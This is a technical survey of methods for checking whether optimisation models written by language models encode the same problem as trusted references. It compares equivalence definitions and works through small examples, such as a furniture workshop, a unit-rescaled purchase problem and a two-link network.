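# Automated equivalence checking of optimisation formulations written by language models

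## Optimisation models, their rewritings and the checking task

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically. It specifies the quantities someone can choose, the limits on the choice, and the number to make as large or as small as possible. A program called a solver then searches for the best choice. Companies schedule staff, route lorries and run power plants this way. For most of the field's history an expert had to write the model by hand, but language models can now write one from a description in plain words. Equivalence checking is the task of deciding whether an optimisation model written by a language model encodes the same problem as a model that someone already trusts. This is hard because there are many correct ways to write the same problem, and changing a single line of a model may change the problem it describes.

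### A small model, with and without its data

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, describe a small workshop that makes desks and bookshelves. A desk earns 50 dollars and a bookshelf 30. Each takes one hour of machine time, the workshop has 100 hours, and the market will absorb at most 70 bookshelves. With $x$ for the number of desks and $y$ for the number of bookshelves, the model reads

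$$\max\; 50x + 30y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y \le 100,\;\; y \le 70,\;\; x, y \ge 0.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the variables, $50x + 30y$ is the objective, and the inequalities are the constraints. The feasible set is the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy every constraint. An hour spent on a desk earns more than an hour spent on a bookshelf, so the workshop earns the most by making 100 desks and no bookshelves. That plan, $(100, 0)$, is the optimiser, and the 5000 dollars it earns is the optimal value.

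Because the objective and constraints are all linear and the variables may take fractional values, this is a linear program, or LP. An LP minimises or maximises $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, where the vector $x$ holds the variables, $c$ the objective's coefficients, and $A$ and $b$ the constraints. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of desks to buy, the model becomes a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. Solvers usually start on a MILP by ignoring the whole-number requirement. The resulting LP, known as the relaxation, is much easier to solve, and the closer its answer is to the whole-number answer, the less searching is left to do. Many of the rewritings below are meant only to bring these two answers closer together.

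Now replace the numbers by symbols: profits $p$ and $q$, machine hours $H$, demand $D$.

$$\max\; px + qy \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y \le H,\;\; y \le D,\;\; x, y \ge 0$$

This is a formulation, and it holds for any sensible profits, hours and demand. Filling in concrete numbers gives an instance, which is what a solver needs. Practitioners routinely keep the two separate. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points to modelling languages such as AMPL and Pyomo, where the model and the data sit in separate files so that a firm can reuse the model on new data.

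The distinction matters for checking because two models can agree on the data someone tried, which is agreement at instance level, without agreeing on all admissible data, which is agreement at formulation level. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. EvoCut, a system in which a language model proposes extra constraints to speed up the solver, proposed one that forbids any three-city loop through the first city. This constraint is harmless with four or more cities, because a valid tour never contains such a loop, but with three cities every tour is such a loop, so the constraint rules out every solution. Tests on larger instances would therefore never reveal the fault.

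### Why generated models need the comparison

Equivalence checking compares a reference model, which someone trusts, with a candidate model, which a language model wrote. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visible errors, where the candidate crashes or the solver declares it infeasible, from silent errors, where the candidate runs and returns a number but encodes the wrong problem. When a language model wrote solver code for IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial modelling problems, silent errors outnumbered visible ones. Three rounds in which the language model reviewed its own work fixed 66.7% of the visible errors but only 21.4% of the silent ones, presumably because nothing in the solver's output showed that the model was wrong.

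Benchmarks therefore need a way to check whether a formulation is correct, and most use a crude one. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early NL4Opt benchmark compared the candidate's objective and constraints directly with the reference's. Later benchmarks, including NLP4LP, MAMO and IndustryOR, solve both models and compare the optimal values. Zhou and colleagues, for example, count a candidate as correct if its optimal value differs from the true one by less than $10^{-6}$.

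The same comparison is now used to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *PEARL* (2026) gives an attempt a reward of 1 when its code runs and the solver's objective value agrees with the reference value; its scorer does not separately check that the solver stopped at an optimum. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) also rewards a match within tolerance and never compares the code with a reference. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) first runs some sanity checks on the written optimisation model, such as whether it minimises when it should, and then bases part of the reward on a match in value.

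Search procedures also need to compare formulations, because they generate many candidates for one problem and must choose which to keep. They compare candidates with one another as well as with a reference. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) describes using a logic solver to check whether two objectives or two sets of constraints are equivalent. SemOPT guides its search with a second language model that scores candidates for faithfulness. To train this scorer, Zhou and colleagues labelled sample candidates as correct or incorrect by their optimal values, then added deliberately damaged versions to the incorrect examples. A candidate that omits a constraint but still has the correct optimal value is therefore labelled correct. For systems like EvoCut, which try to improve an existing model, the original model serves as the reference.

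Checking is difficult because a correct candidate can look very different from its reference. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found some examples in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, which gave 11 language models 561 tasks that also had expert models. In one task, many production blocks share one pool of labour. GPT-5.5 wrote a model with a variable for how intensively each block runs in each of ten modes. The expert wrote the dual, a companion model that every LP has and that shares its optimal value when an optimum exists. The dual has a single price for labour and one bound per block. The two models share no variables, and one maximises while the other minimises, but they have the same optimal value. GPT-5.5's model took about 236 times as long to solve. The dual gives a price for labour rather than a production plan, so whether it is a full answer depends on what the user wanted. Li and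 colleagues note that the optimal value is not enough when the task asks for the original decisions.

### The common rewritings

A model is a reformulation of another if solving it lets a user recover an optimal solution of the original. A solution map is the function that converts a solution of one model into a solution of the other. For a renamed model the map only relabels the variables, but for other models it involves some arithmetic. Zhai and colleagues built a collection of test pairs by applying common rewritings to known models, and several examples in the table come from that collection.

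| Rewriting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming and reordering | $\max 50x + 30y$; $x + y \le 100$; $y \le 70$ | $\max 30b + 50d$; $b \le 70$; $b + d \le 100$ |
| Rescaling units | $\min 4x + 6y$, in dollars | $\min 400x + 600y$, in cents |
| Slack variable | $x + 2y \le 5$ | $x + 2y + s = 5$, $s \ge 0$ |
| Objective moved into a constraint | $\min 4x + 6y$ | $\min z$, with $z = 4x + 6y$ |
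| Splitting a variable | $x$, of either sign | $x^+ - x^-$, with $x^+, x^- \ge 0$ |
| Valid inequality | $a + b \le 1$, $b + c \le 1$, $a + c \le 1$, each variable 0 or 1 | the same, plus $a + b + c \le 1$ |
| Symmetry-breaking constraint | two identical vans with loads $L_1$ and $L_2$ | the same, plus $L_1 \ge L_2$ |
| Auxiliary variable | a cost on the product $ab$, with $a$ and $b$ each 0 or 1 | a cost on $w$, with $w \le a$, $w \le b$, $w \ge a + b - 1$, $w$ 0 or 1 |

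Renaming changes only the names in a model. Rescaling the objective keeps every solution and its rank but changes the optimal value. Adding a slack variable, which measures the unused part of a limit, turns an inequality into an equation and gives the new model one more variable than the original. Splitting a variable into the difference of two others also adds a variable, and each old solution then corresponds to infinitely many new ones. For example, the value 3 can be written as $3 - 0$, $4 - 1$ or $10 - 7$.

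The extra constraint in the row on valid inequalities (also known as cuts) does not change the problem. If no two of the three variables can equal 1 together, their sum can never exceed 1, so the constraint removes no whole-number solution. It does remove the fractional point where all three equal one half, which the relaxation would otherwise allow. Modellers add such constraints to help the solver. They also tighten constants. Li and colleagues use the example $x \le 2 + 8(1 - z)$, where $z$ is a yes/no variable that limits $x$ to at most 2 when it equals 1. If $x$ never exceeds 6 anyway, the 8 can be replaced by a 4. Both versions allow the same values of $x$ when $z$ is 0 or 1, but at $z = \tfrac12$ the limit on $x$ drops from 6 to 4.

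Symmetry breaking is the difficult case because it removes solutions, some of which may be optimal. For example, it might remove a plan that puts 5 tonnes in the first van and 8 in the second, but keep the plan with those loads swapped. Both plans cost the same, so the user loses nothing. A check that requires identical feasible sets or identical lists of optimal solutions would nevertheless reject the rewriting.

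Auxiliary variables can make a model look very different. Robbins and colleagues describe two classic formulations of the travelling-salesman problem. Both have a yes/no variable for each possible leg of the tour, and both must prevent the tour from splitting into separate loops. The Dantzig–Fulkerson–Johnson formulation does this with a constraint for each subset of cities, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of cities. The Miller–Tucker–Zemlin formulation gives each city an extra variable for its position in the tour and needs far fewer constraints. Dropping the position variables from a Miller–Tucker–Zemlin solution gives a Dantzig–Fulkerson–Johnson solution.

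Researchers disagree about parts of this list. Wang and colleagues accept only renaming and reordering. They treat a model with slack variables as a different formulation because, in their view, it departs from the physical meaning of the text, and they acknowledge that this standard is stricter than usual in operations research. Two other groups disagree about replacing a whole number $x \le 10^6$ by its decimal digits, seven variables that each run from 0 to 9. Zhai and colleagues, who verify one instance at a time, list this rewriting as equivalent, while Robbins and colleagues, who require validity on all data, list it as invalid. Both labels make sense, since seven digits suffice for a limit of one million but fail as soon as new data require a number above 9,999,999.

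### Two kinds of error, and two pairs that provoke them

A checker makes a false acceptance when it calls two different problems equivalent, and a false rejection when it calls two equivalent formulations different. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal give a pair of models for each error.

**The WORKSHOP pair.** The first model is the workshop's, as above. The second is the same model without the line $y \le 70$:

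$$\max\; 50x + 30y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y \le 100,\;\; x, y \ge 0.$$

Both models have an optimal value of 5000 dollars, at 100 desks and no bookshelves, because the limit on bookshelves has no effect when the best plan contains none. They are still different problems. If a bookshelf instead earns 50 dollars and a desk 30, the optimal plan in the first model is 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, for 4400 dollars. In the second, it is 100 bookshelves, for a calculated profit of 5000 dollars, although nobody will buy the last 30 bookshelves. The difference would not harm a user who ran the model only once, with the original numbers, but it matters because people write models to use them again.

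**The UNITS pair.** A company needs at least 100 units of material. One supplier charges 4 dollars a unit and can deliver 60, another charges 6 dollars and can deliver 70. The first model counts the cost in dollars,

$$\min\; 4x + 6y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y \ge 100,\;\; x \le 60,\;\; y \le 70,\;\; x, y \ge 0,$$

and the second has the same constraints but minimises $400x + 600y$, the cost in cents. Both tell the company to buy 60 units from the cheaper supplier and 40 from the other. Their optimal values are 480 and 48,000. This is one problem, and a checker that looks only at the two numbers will reject it.

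The harm done by an error depends on how the check is used. In a benchmark, false acceptances inflate a language model's score and false rejections depress it. The harm lasts longer in training, where a false acceptance rewards the language model for leaving out a constraint and a false rejection penalises it for a sound modelling choice that differs from the reference. In a search, a false rejection may discard the faster of two correct models, and the case of the shared labour pool shows how large the difference in speed can be. In deployment, a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection, because it puts a wrong model into use as approved, while a false rejection only takes up an expert's time reviewing a correct one. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that people may rely too heavily on such approvals in fields like healthcare logistics.

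Both errors occur in practice. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) examined the formulations that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote for 173 problems, each in two wordings, giving 346 attempts per language model. In 49, 35 and 25 attempts respectively, the candidate ran but provably differed from the reference in at least one respect. In 25, 8 and 18 attempts, a structural comparison rejected a candidate whose feasible set was provably the same as the reference's after their variables were matched. These figures only roughly indicate how often each error occurs, because a difference in one respect may be harmless, such as using cents instead of dollars, and two optimisation models with the same feasible set may have different objectives.

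A checker can answer yes or no, or it can abstain by returning "not decided". Abstaining avoids both errors but leaves work for someone else. A checker can also support its verdict with a certificate, a compact piece of evidence that an independent program can recheck. For the WORKSHOP pair, a single point is enough. The point with 0 desks and 100 bookshelves satisfies every constraint of the second model but violates $y \le 70$ in the first, so the two feasible sets differ. Anyone can confirm this by substitution.

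## What it means for two formulations to encode the same problem

Whether an acceptance is false depends on how equivalence is defined, and researchers define it in several ways. Some definitions allow two formulations to differ only in the order of their lines, while others require only that they have the same optimal objective value. Any of these definitions can apply at instance level or at formulation level.

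### Five ways in which two models can agree

The strictest relation is isomorphism, where reordering the variables and constraints of one instance produces the other exactly. If the first instance minimises $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, the second has costs $Q^\top c$, matrix $PAQ$ and limits $Pb$, where the permutation matrices $P$ and $Q$ reorder the constraints and variables respectively. For two formulations to be isomorphic, Wang and colleagues require the same pair of reorderings to work for all data.

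A looser relation compares the reference's feasible set, $F_R$, with the candidate's, $F_C$, using a map $\varphi$ that translates the candidate's variables into the reference's. The sets agree under the map when $\varphi(F_C) = F_R$. Zhu and Xu let $\varphi$ reorder variables and replace a yes/no variable $x$ by $1 - x$, so that a variable meaning "open" in one model can correspond to one meaning "closed" in the other.

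If the candidate has extra variables, no reordering can line the two models up. Zhu and Xu then use a projection $\pi$ from the candidate's variables to the reference's, and a second map $\sigma$ that rebuilds a full candidate solution. They require

$$\pi(F_C) \subseteq F_R, \qquad \sigma(F_R) \subseteq F_C, \qquad \pi(\sigma(x)) = x.$$

Together these give $\pi(F_C) = F_R$, because every reference solution $x$ is the projection of the feasible candidate solution $\sigma(x)$. For the slack variable in $x + 2y + s = 5$, the projection drops $s$ and $\sigma$ sets $s = 5 - x - 2y$.

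The other three relations involve the objective. Two models rank plans the same way if, for any two plans $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the candidate model, the candidate's objective ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ exactly when the reference's objective ranks $\varphi(y_1)$ above $\varphi(y_2)$. This holds whenever $f_C(y) = \alpha f_R(\varphi(y)) + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$, where $f_C$ and $f_R$ are the two objectives. In the UNITS pair, $\alpha$ is 100. The optimal plans match if $\varphi$ maps the candidate's optimal plans one to one onto the reference's. The optimal values match if they are equal.

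Apart from isomorphism, none of these relations implies any other. The table compares pairs of models under the identity map, which leaves every variable unchanged.

| Pair | Feasible sets | Ranking | Optimisers | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITS | same | same | same | different |
| WORKSHOP, original profits | different | same | same | same |
| WORKSHOP, profits swapped | different | same | different | different |
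| $\min x$ and $\max x$, with $0 \le x \le 1$ | same | different | different | different |
| $\min x$ and $\min 1 - x$, with $x$ 0 or 1 | same | different | different | same |
| $\min x + 2y$ and $\min 2x + y$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 | same | different | same | same |

Some combinations of these conditions do imply others. Isomorphic models agree in all four columns. Zhu and Xu also prove that if $\varphi$ pairs the two feasible sets one to one and the rankings agree, then the optimisers match. If some plan beat an optimiser's partner in the second model, that plan's own partner would beat the optimiser in the first, which is impossible. A shared ranking does not guarantee equal optimal values, which need the objectives themselves to agree.

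Whether two models are equivalent can depend on how their variables are mapped to each other. Zhu and Xu's pair $\min x$ and $\min 1 - x$ lead to opposite decisions under the identity map, but the map $x \mapsto 1 - x$ turns one model into the other. This second map is the right one if $x = 1$ means "open the plant" in one model and "close the plant" in the other. If $x$ means the same thing in both, one of the models is wrong. The algebra is identical in the two cases, so a checker that can choose any map can miss the mistake unless it also checks what the variables represent.

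### Definitions based on recovering a solution

Mathematicians disagreed about what counts as a "reformulation" well before language models wrote any. Liberti (2008), in *Reformulations in Mathematical Programming*, reviews two earlier definitions. The first, by Hanif Sherali, requires a one-to-one correspondence between the two feasible sets and a monotonic function $\tau$ that turns one objective into the other. Liberti objects that this excludes many useful transformations, such as replacing $x$ with $x^+ - x^-$, which gives each original solution infinitely many counterparts. He grants that under some conditions the strict definition lets an analyst transfer sensitivity results (how the optimum responds to changes in the data) from one model to the other.

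The second attempt, which Liberti traces to a 1997 paper by Charles Audet, Pierre Hansen and colleagues, asks only that the user can get an answer back. Robbins and colleagues state it as follows. A formulation $M'$ is a reformulation of $M$ if there is a map $\Phi_p$ that turns any data $p$ for $M$ into data for $M'$, such that:

- whenever $M(p)$ has an optimal solution, so does $M'(\Phi_p(p))$;
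- an algorithm can turn every optimal solution of $M'(\Phi_p(p))$ into an optimal solution of $M(p)$ in polynomial time.

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Without this limit, the conversion could solve $M$ from scratch without using $M'$. The definition as stated puts no time limit on $\Phi_p$, however, so that map could solve $M$ and store the answer in the new data. Robbins and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by fixing the data map before they check anything.

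Liberti has two complaints about the time limit: a polynomial algorithm may be too slow to use, and the rule shuts out slower conversions that work well enough in practice. He also notes that the definition may lose some of the optima. His own classification therefore asks which optima survive. A global optimum is the best plan overall, while a local optimum is a plan that no nearby feasible plan beats. Let $\phi$ map the feasible solutions of a new model $Q$ to those of the original $P$. Then:

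- $Q$ is a *narrowing* of $P$ if $\phi$ sends every global optimum of $Q$ to a global optimum of $P$;
- $Q$ is a *global reformulation* if, in addition, every global optimum of $P$ is the image of one in $Q$;
- $Q$ is a *local reformulation* if the same two conditions hold for local optima;
- $Q$ is an *opt-reformulation* if it is both a global and a local reformulation.

His other two categories are relaxations, which enlarge the feasible set, and approximations, which become one of the other types only in the limit. Symmetry breaking, as with the two vans, fits among the narrowings because it keeps at least one optimal plan. The relations also have a direction. If a model has a single optimum and we add a variable $w$ between 0 and 1 that appears nowhere else, the larger model is an opt-reformulation of the smaller one. The smaller model is not an opt-reformulation of the larger one, because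 its single optimum cannot be mapped onto infinitely many optima.

Wang and colleagues give a similar definition, "model-lossless-reduction", before they settle on isomorphism, which a program can test. The definition requires a map $F$ that turns optimal solutions of the first model into optimal solutions of the second for any data, and it requires the second model to be infeasible or unbounded whenever the first is. It sets no time limit on $F$, and as written it hardly needs one, because $F$ is fixed before the data are known and so cannot solve a particular instance. For the same reason, $F$ can drop a slack variable but cannot compute one, since the slack depends on a limit given in the data.

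### Quasi-Karp equivalence and its trouble with linear programs

Zhai and colleagues adapted their definition from the Karp reduction in complexity theory, which turns each instance of one yes/no problem into an instance of another with the same answer, in polynomial time. They map solutions instead of instances. To allow for symmetry breaking, they also drop the requirement that a "no" must become a "no", so a suboptimal solution of the candidate may map to anything, including an optimal solution of the reference.

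Let $\alpha$ be the reference and $\alpha'$ the candidate. The candidate is Quasi-Karp equivalent to the reference if an algorithm $\mathcal{A}(\alpha, \alpha')$ produces a map $f$ such that:

- if $x^*$ is an optimal solution of $\alpha'$, then $f(x^*)$ is an optimal solution of $\alpha$;
- computing $f$ takes polynomial time;
- $\mathcal{A}$ itself runs in polynomial time for all $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$.

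Quasi-Karp equivalence runs one way, despite its name. Suppose the reference plans a delivery tour, and the candidate plans the same tour and also solves an unrelated packing problem, with the two costs added together. Dropping the packing variables from the candidate's optimal solution leaves the best tour, so the candidate is Quasi-Karp equivalent to the reference. The reference is not equivalent to the candidate, because knowing the best tour does not help solve the packing problem.

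The time limit on $f$ prevents $\mathcal{A}$ from quickly writing out a complete solver for the reference and returning that program as $f$. The time limit on $\mathcal{A}$ prevents it from solving the reference itself and returning an $f$ that always outputs the answer.

For a linear program the second loophole stays open, because polynomial-time algorithms for LPs exist. Take the workshop as the reference and the purchasing model from the UNITS pair as the candidate. $\mathcal{A}$ solves the workshop, finds 100 desks and no bookshelves, and returns the map

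$$f(\text{anything}) = (100, 0).$$

Every condition holds, so a model for buying material is Quasi-Karp equivalent to a model for making furniture. The same trick works for any LP reference that has an optimum, whatever the candidate is, so the definition rules out almost nothing on LPs.

Zhai and colleagues themselves consider this notion of equivalence meaningful only if the problem is NP-hard and both formulations have feasible solutions and finite optimal values. NP-hard problems, such as the travelling-salesman problem, have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most experts believe that none exists. Their test collection goes beyond this limit by including 53 LPs from which they deleted a constraint that matters at the optimum. They label each result as not equivalent to the original, which is sensible, but the definition does not support that label. Their checker, EquivaMap, avoids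 the trick of solving the reference first only because it asks a language model for linear maps between the variables.

Robbins and colleagues applied the restriction when they evaluated their own method, using only the 16 NP-hard problems among the 20 they had collected. Excluding linear programs leaves a significant gap, since a lot of everyday planning consists of them.

### Definitions that cover every feasible plan

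Two newer definitions look beyond the optimal solutions. Robbins and colleagues designed theirs, *constructive reformulation*, so that a proof assistant could check it. It keeps the data map $\Phi_p$ and adds three more: a forward map $\Phi_{\text{fwd}}$ from solutions of $M$ to solutions of $M'$, a backward map $\Phi_{\text{bwd}}$ that takes polynomial time, and a map $\Phi_{\text{obj}}$ between objective values. With both models written as minimisation, $M'$ is a constructive reformulation of $M$ if, for every set of data:

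- the forward map sends feasible solutions of $M$ to feasible solutions of $M'$, and the backward map does the reverse;
- $\Phi_{\text{obj}}$ is strictly increasing;
- $f'(\Phi_{\text{fwd}}(x)) = \Phi_{\text{obj}}(f(x))$ for every feasible $x$ of $M$, and $f'(x') = \Phi_{\text{obj}}(f(\Phi_{\text{bwd}}(x')))$ for every feasible $x'$ of $M'$.

The listed conditions guarantee that an optimum of $M$ can be recovered from an optimum of $M'$, even though they don't mention optimality. Let $x'$ be optimal for $M'$, and let $x$ be its backward image. If some $\hat{x}$ in $M$ had a lower objective value than $x$, the forward map would send $\hat{x}$ to a solution of $M'$ with a lower objective value than $x'$, which is impossible because $x'$ is optimal. Every constructive reformulation is therefore a reformulation in Audet's sense, and proving that the conditions hold doesn't require reasoning about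 which solutions are optimal.

The definition covers many common rewritings. For the UNITS pair, both solution maps are the identity and $\Phi_{\text{obj}}(v) = 100v$. For the two vans, the forward map swaps the loads if they are in the wrong order, and the swap leaves the cost unchanged.

The definition is still too permissive for individual LP instances. Suppose the objective ranges from 0 to 5000 in one model and from 480 to 900 in the other. A function can stretch one interval onto the other, and a solver can quickly find a feasible solution with any value in either interval, so unrelated LPs qualify as reformulations of each other. Matching unrelated formulations this way is much harder, because $\Phi_{\text{obj}}$ has to be the same function for all data. Robbins and colleagues nevertheless keep the restriction to NP-hard problems.

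The other definition comes from Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, a program that checks certificates for rewritten MILPs. They call the criterion MI\_OPT. It applies to two concrete instances $M$ and $N$, both written as minimisation, and requires a map $F$ from the feasible solutions of $M$ to those of $N$ with

$$f_N(F(x)) \le f_M(x) \quad \text{for every feasible } x,$$

along with a second map from $N$ to $M$ that satisfies the same condition. In words, someone who holds any plan in either model can get a plan in the other that costs no more. It follows that the two models have the same optimal value, since neither can beat the other. It also follows that they are feasible or infeasible together, and that each map sends an optimal plan to an optimal plan.

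Unlike a constructive reformulation, MI\_OPT allows a map to improve a plan. But MI\_OPT also requires both objectives to use the same scale. The UNITS pair fails this requirement because no plan priced in cents has an objective value as low as 480.

MI\_OPT places no other restriction on the maps. If both models have optimal solutions with equal values, then mapping every plan to an optimal solution of the other model satisfies the definition. So wherever optimal solutions exist, MI\_OPT holds exactly when the optimal values are equal. The WORKSHOP pair passes at its original profits, which is the correct verdict for that one instance. It does not need a constant map, because replacing each bookshelf with a desk turns the plan $(x, y)$ into $(x + y, 0)$, which respects the 100 hours and the limit on bookshelves and earns at least as much.

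MI\_OPT requires the maps to come with a proof that covers every feasible plan, whereas a comparison of two solver outputs requires no such proof.

### One small network under every definition

Bai and colleagues motivate their criterion with a network in which goods pass through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. Up to two units can be sent. With $a$ and $b$ as yes/no variables for the links and $q \in \{0, 1, 2\}$ for the quantity, the original model is

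$$\min\; a + 2b - 2q \quad\text{subject to}\quad q \le 2a,\;\; q \le 2b.$$

Since opening only one link is pointless, an AI agent replaces the two switches by a single yes/no variable $z$:

$$\min\; 3z - 2q \quad\text{subject to}\quad q \le 2z.$$

Any planner would be happy with the second model. Both recommend opening everything and sending two units, at a net cost of $-1$.

The two-switch model has six feasible plans. Sending nothing allows any of the four switch settings, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 3. Sending one or two units requires both links to be open, and the net cost is 1 for one unit and $-1$ for two. The one-switch model has four feasible plans. Sending nothing costs 0 or 3, depending on the switch, and sending one or two units costs 1 or $-1$, as before.

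Six plans cannot pair off with four, so no one-to-one correspondence exists. The objective values rule out a constructive reformulation as well. Its conditions on the objective force $\Phi_{\text{obj}}$ to carry the set of values that occur in one model exactly onto the set that occurs in the other. A strictly increasing function never merges two values, so the sets must be the same size. Here they are

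$$\{-1, 0, 1, 2, 3\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{-1, 0, 1, 3\}.$$

The plan that opens only the second link and sends nothing has value 2. Nobody would choose this plan, but it alone is enough to disqualify the rewriting in both directions.

This difficulty does not arise with MI\_OPT. The map from two switches to one sets $z = 0$ if $q = 0$ and $z = 1$ otherwise. It turns the foolish plan into "do nothing", which reduces the cost from 2 to 0. The map in the other direction sets $a = b = z$ and leaves the cost unchanged.

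The table gives the verdict under each definition. In the first verdict column, the one-switch model is the candidate and the two-switch model is the reference. The second verdict column swaps these roles.

| Definition | One-switch candidate | Two-switch candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | fails | fails | two variables against three |
| Sherali's one-to-one correspondence | fails | fails | four plans against six |
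| Equal feasible sets after projection | does not apply | holds | take $z = a$; rebuild with $a = b = z$ |
| Same ranking | holds | fails | five values cannot keep their order among four |
| Opt-reformulation | fails | holds | four local optima cannot cover six |
| Global reformulation and narrowing | holds | holds | each model has one optimiser |
| Audet's definition | holds | holds | the optimisers convert at once |
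| Quasi-Karp equivalence | holds | holds | $(z, q) \mapsto (z, z, q)$ and $(a, b, q) \mapsto (a, q)$ |
| Constructive reformulation | fails | fails | five objective values against four |
| MI\_OPT | holds | holds | the maps above |
| Equal optimal value | holds | holds | both are $-1$ |

The opt-reformulation row depends on how local optima are defined in integer models. Each feasible solution is an isolated point with no neighbours that could be better, so it counts as a local optimum.

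When the definition is applied to a single instance, whether a rewriting counts as a constructive reformulation can also depend on irrelevant data. Suppose each unit earns 1 instead of 2. The objective values of both the two-switch and one-switch models are then 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rewriting now qualifies for this instance, with a forward map that turns "open the first link and send nothing" into "open both and send two units", because both have an objective value of 1. Yet the price of the goods has nothing to do with whether one switch can replace two. The rewriting still fails for a formulation that allows both prices, because the definition then covers both sets of data.

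MI\_OPT does not cover other data. Suppose a subsidy makes the cost of opening the first link $-1$, and the second link costs 10. With goods still earning 2 a unit, the best plan in the two-switch model is to open the first link, send nothing and collect the subsidy, for a net cost of $-1$. In the one-switch model, the net cost cannot go below 0. Merging the switches is safe for every data set only if neither opening cost is ever negative.

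### The dispute over strictness

Wang and colleagues argue for the strictest standard, isomorphism. They want to keep to the physical meaning of the text, which is why they reject even an added slack variable. They also want to detect differences in a formulation's strength, meaning how tight its relaxation is. Their practical reason is that a program can test isomorphism without solving any optimisation problem.

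Zhai and colleagues class the slack-variable rewriting as equivalent and count it as an error when a checker rejects it. Bai and colleagues also consider identical feasible sets too strict a requirement, since a good rewriting may deliberately exclude feasible solutions that cannot be optimal.

The critics have the better argument about slack variables. The slack $s$ in $x + y + s = 100$ is a physical quantity, the number of idle machine hours. Isomorphism is a good reason to accept a candidate, because isomorphic models agree in every respect, but a lack of isomorphism is very weak evidence against a candidate.

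A better argument for strictness, which doesn't depend on the wording of the text, is that people edit models. Suppose the network's owner later decides that the second link must stay open for emergencies while the first is closed for repairs. The two-switch model can express this with two short constraints, but the one-switch model cannot express it at all. When two feasible sets match under a map, adding a constraint to one and its translation to the other removes the same plans from both, so the sets still match. Formulations that agree only on the optimum may stop agreeing after an edit, as the WORKSHOP pair does when only the prices change.

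Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may reject a rewriting that removes only non-optimal plans, and they leave weaker notions to future work. One weaker notion would combine the two newer definitions, letting the maps improve a plan, as MI\_OPT does, and letting an increasing function rescale the objective, as constructive reformulation does. This would accept both the network and the UNITS pair, but on a single instance it would also accept nearly any other pair of models. For any two models with optimal values $v$ and $v'$, shifting the objective by $v' - v$ and mapping every plan to an optimal plan of the other model satisfies all the conditions. The combined definition is a meaningful test only if the rescaling function must be the same for all data, or if a time limit keeps the maps from solving the models.

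The right definition depends on how the model will be used. For a single run on known data, MI\_OPT is enough if both models use the same units. A model that people will reuse on new data needs a formulation-level definition with the data map fixed in advance. If they will also add constraints to it, the definition should require matching feasible sets.

### How hard each relation is to decide

Testing isomorphism means checking whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this, although fast tests settle many cases. Nobody has shown the problem to be NP-hard either.

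For LPs, comparing feasible sets is easy when the map between the variables is known. Every plan the candidate allows satisfies a reference constraint $a^\top x \le b$ if the maximum of $a^\top x$ over the candidate's feasible set is at most $b$. Checking both directions takes one LP for each constraint in either formulation. Finding the map is harder, because $n$ variables have $n!$ orderings. Zhu and Xu claim a complete search only for models with at most seven variables, which have up to 5040 orderings.

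Integer variables make the comparison hard even when the map is known. If the reference model has no feasible solution, the feasible sets are equal only if the candidate has none either, and deciding whether an MILP has a feasible solution is NP-complete. For models with only binary variables, Zhu and Xu check every assignment, and the number of assignments doubles with each added variable.

Optimal values are also easy to compare for LPs, since both can be solved, but hard for MILPs. If the reference MILP has a single feasible plan, with value $v$, then checking whether the optimal values agree means deciding whether the candidate's optimum is exactly $v$, which is as hard as the optimisation problem itself. Comparing optimal plans is no easier, since even confirming that a given plan is optimal can take a full search. Rankings are easier to compare, at least when one objective is visibly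 a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, because then only the coefficients need comparing.

A formulation usually has infinitely many possible data sets, so a program cannot check them one by one. Robbins and colleagues call Audet's definition difficult to verify for this reason and because it requires an argument about optimality. Wang and colleagues describe their own solution-preserving relation as often intractable in practice.

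Checking a proposed map is generally easier than finding one. RPX, for example, receives the maps and a proof along with the two models, and does not search for them. That leaves the hard work to whoever writes the proof. If the only map anyone can find is the constant one, the proof has to establish the optimal value, so writing the proof is as hard as solving the model.

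## Comparing optimal values on one data set and on many random ones

Most benchmarks and training pipelines solve the two models and compare their optimal values, usually on one data set, because this takes little programming. This check produces both false acceptances and false rejections. Testing on more data sets, if they are carefully chosen, removes many of the false acceptances but does not fix the false rejections.

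### One data set

Zhai and colleagues call the single-instance check *execution accuracy*. A program carries it out as follows:

1. Run the candidate's code with the problem's numbers filled in.
2. Pass the resulting instance to a solver and read the optimal value $v_C$.
3. Get the reference's optimal value $v_R$, either by solving the reference or by looking up a stored label.
4. Accept the candidate if $|v_C - v_R| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

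Some versions scale the tolerance with the optimal value. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) allows a difference of up to 0.01% of the reference value.

The check accepts the WORKSHOP pair because both optimal values are 5,000, even though one formulation is missing the cap on bookshelves. It rejects the UNITS pair because the optimal values are 480 and 48,000. Both results are wrong for formulations that people will reuse.

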